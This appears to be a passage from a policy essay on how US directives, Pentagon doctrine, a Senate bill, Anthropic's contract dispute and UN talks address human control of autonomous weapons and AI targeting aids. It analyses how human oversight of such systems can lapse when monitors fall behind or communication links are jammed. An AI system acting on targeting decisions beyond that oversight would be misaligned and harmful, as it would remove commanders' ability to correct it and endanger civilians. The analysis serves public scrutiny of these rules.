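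The commander who authorises the weapon's use decides its purpose. Designers must make the weapon stay within the limits of that decision, and testers must show that it can complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask an operator. Taken literally, this rule is very demanding, because a commander's intentions can change while the weapon is in the air. In practice, testers can only check the weapon against the intentions entered before launch. A weapon that destroys a radar inside its area and before its deadline will pass, even if headquarters has cancelled the raid that the strike was meant to support.

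Operators need training and a display they can readily understand. If a weapon's software changes through learning, testers have to examine it again, which would rule out nightly updates that leave its certificate out of date. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent military need, but Congress must now be told.

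The directive covers weapons, so Maven and other decision-support systems fall outside it. This is a large gap because, at Minab, the missiles reached the location people had chosen and the mistake was in the target list.

Such software is subject to much softer guidance. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. "It's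 a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but a supervisor cannot notice that a system has gone wrong if nobody is monitoring it.

### When the machine moves first

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That is probably too strong, because press reports in June still described the requirement as current policy, and the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. The memo may still have weakened the requirement in practice, since officials told to hurry have less reason to insist on a flexible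 word like "appropriate".

The Pentagon then revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets and approved the new text in April. It did not release the text, but Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV carried their account. According to the doctrine, a person now initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

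The change affects what happens when people fall behind. Suppose software proposes 200 strikes in a night and the officer on duty does not get to 20 of them. Those 20 wait if a person has to start each strike, but they go ahead without anyone having considered them if the software starts them and the officer only monitors.

Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, so understanding the purpose is still their job, even though the machine acts first. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

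A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This could be true today without contradicting the chapter, which is about the future. But the official must have been using "AI" in a sense that excludes the automatic Phalanx gun.

### A directive that is overdue

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Designers have to build these properties in. The Associated Press story *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Broadband Breakfast,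 adds that the military must adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

Respecting the chain of command could mean two different things. It could mean that a weapon never attacks without authority from someone entitled to give it. Arkin's governor would help with this, because it blocks any attack that no order covers. But it might instead mean that a weapon must never refuse an authorised order, and a governor that also blocks ordered attacks near hospitals would conflict with that requirement.

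Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, described a third idea in the same story. He can imagine AI determining what to hit, as long as people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

The memorandum's 90-day deadline for the Pentagon passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The department has been quicker to reorganise. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command to reach initial operating capability. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, while "winning the cost exchange".

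### The Senate's version

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, that would turn the directive's central requirement into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee added provisions requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its attack. The system would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to give its controllers adequate data. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

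The committee therefore relies on the supervisor as well as the commander. Its approach is more specific than the directive's, but it has the usual problems of supervision. An operator with a stop button and plenty of data may still have only nine seconds per target, or no communications link to the system.

Record-keeping would be the most useful addition. The military would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. Investigators could use these records to examine whether AI had contributed to a death. The bill would also require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, although the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

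Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the provision, which it credits to Senator Mark Kelly, would prevent people from being removed from the "kill chain". That seems overstated, because the requirements Liang lists include supervision and a way to stop the weapon but not approval of every attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill does exclude machines entirely from one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

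Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that a statute might be worth having because the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. He also fears that the provision could preserve the appearance of human control while actual control erodes.

The House committee's version contains much less and mainly instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the contents of the final act were still undecided in early October. The 30 November memo still included plans in case Congress did not pass the powers sought for the new command, so the clauses on human judgement had probably not become law by then either.

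### Any lawful use

Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to add mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons to its Pentagon contracts, which had never covered either use. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the company refused the weapons use because today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" and because, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops show every day.

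More testing and better models could remove the worry about reliability. The worry about judgement bears more directly on whether a machine understands its mission, and Amodei attributes that understanding to the troops. He still leaves open the possibility of machines selecting and attacking targets alone. He writes that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but need guardrails "which don't exist today". Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, and by his account the department did not accept.

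Anthropic's limit would keep Claude from firing a missile by itself, but not from helping overworked staff choose the wrong building. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Presumably this is because people made the final decision.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Hegseth had told the department in January to demand this term from its suppliers. Under it, the commander and the military's lawyers would decide what a model may do. There is a good case for this, because the public can vote out a government but not a software company, and a commander who depends on a model needs to know it will work in battle. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage by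 foreign adversaries.

OpenAI, by contrast, quickly signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its products for any lawful purpose, according to Human Rights Watch.

The courts have split over the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one version and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the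 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

The majority's fear is reasonable for a model that might refuse a request halfway through an operation. It is weaker for a contract that keeps the model out of a weapon, since a model that was never installed cannot shut down in flight. The June memorandum also addresses part of the problem, because it bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. But the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their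 products. If a supplier can't switch its model off, the main remaining dispute is over who decides what the model is for.

The limit set by "any lawful use" can also change. American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking a supplier. If Congress enacted the Senate text, however, a weapon that nobody could supervise or stop would become unlawful, and OpenAI's contract would exclude it without being amended. A clear statute would make disputes over one company's terms less important.

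### Two more years in Geneva

United Nations talks have so far produced a description of autonomous weapons, which the expert group settled in September, but no binding rules on their use. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then held a review conference that ended on 21 November. Anews reports that they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was "still open".

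The convention's members decide by consensus, so a handful of states can block what the rest want. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as its February 2023 political declaration on military AI. But in October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the ban on targeting people, a weapon would not have to tell a fighter from a farmer or recognise a surrender, the tasks that most require it to understand behaviour. It could still kill people inside or beside an object it attacks, and the proposal leaves the people who use the weapon to judge whether that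 harm would be excessive.

Designers would have to do most of the work of complying with the ban on unpredictable weapons, and its effect would depend on what "unpredictable" means. A homing torpedo steers predictably but may hit a fishing boat. A language model might choose sensibly in nearly every test but give a different answer when a tester repeats the question. If the ban covered any weapon whose choices nobody could work out in advance, it would prohibit most systems that could reason about a commander's intent.

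Neither ban would reach Lavender, because a person approves each of its suggestions.

Britain may be moving in the opposite direction from the Red Cross. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. If Britain dropped the requirement, the commander who launched a weapon and the engineers who wrote its target profile would have to supply the understanding that now comes from the person choosing the target. The official's argument is about speed and competition and leaves out how they would do this. It also breaks with the preference for supervised automation in the ministry's 2017 guide.

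### What the words leave open

We can compare these texts using the earlier example of a loitering weapon hunting a radar beside a clinic. Headquarters has cancelled the raid that the strike was meant to support, but it cannot tell the weapon because the enemy has jammed the radio link. The strike might have been proportionate while the raid was on, but it no longer is.

| Text | Who is meant to understand the purpose | What it offers once the link is down |
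|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The commander, when authorising the weapon's use | The time and area limits set before launch |
| April targeting doctrine | The commander, with a person monitoring | Little, since monitoring has stopped |
| Senate text for the 2027 act | The commander and a supervisor who can intervene | A fail-safe for manual control, which may need the same link |
| Anthropic's terms | Trained troops | Claude would not be in the weapon, though another company's model could be |
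| Red Cross proposal | The people who use the weapon | A ban if the weapon is unpredictable, otherwise restrictions that states have yet to agree |

None of these texts makes the machine responsible for stopping a strike. That is defensible given how models have performed in tests, but it means the strike goes ahead unless the weapon's time limit expires first.

The key words give commanders little help in deciding whether to accept that risk. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, told Small Wars Journal that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are both open to interpretation. Some people also argue that designers can build the checks into the weapon, so an engineer's decision made years before the weapon is used might count as human judgment. The meaning of "autonomous" is also disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t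 Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) discusses the Pentagon's failure to settle what the word covers and favours updating the current definitions.

Context is even harder to write into a rule. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2016 that a weapon's autonomy depends on how precisely people specify its target in place, time and description, and on how much freedom it has in carrying out the task. The same drone might search one field for ten minutes on one mission and a whole town for six hours on the next. The service therefore warned lawmakers against judging each type of weapon as a whole instead of setting conditions for its use. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 take place before development and before fielding, when nobody knows the details of later missions.

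A rule requiring commanders to record the reason for each attack could narrow the gap, since staff and investigators could then check that reason against the plan. The Senate's record-keeping clause comes closest to this, but it covers the data and logic a system uses to select a target, not the commander's reason for sending the system.
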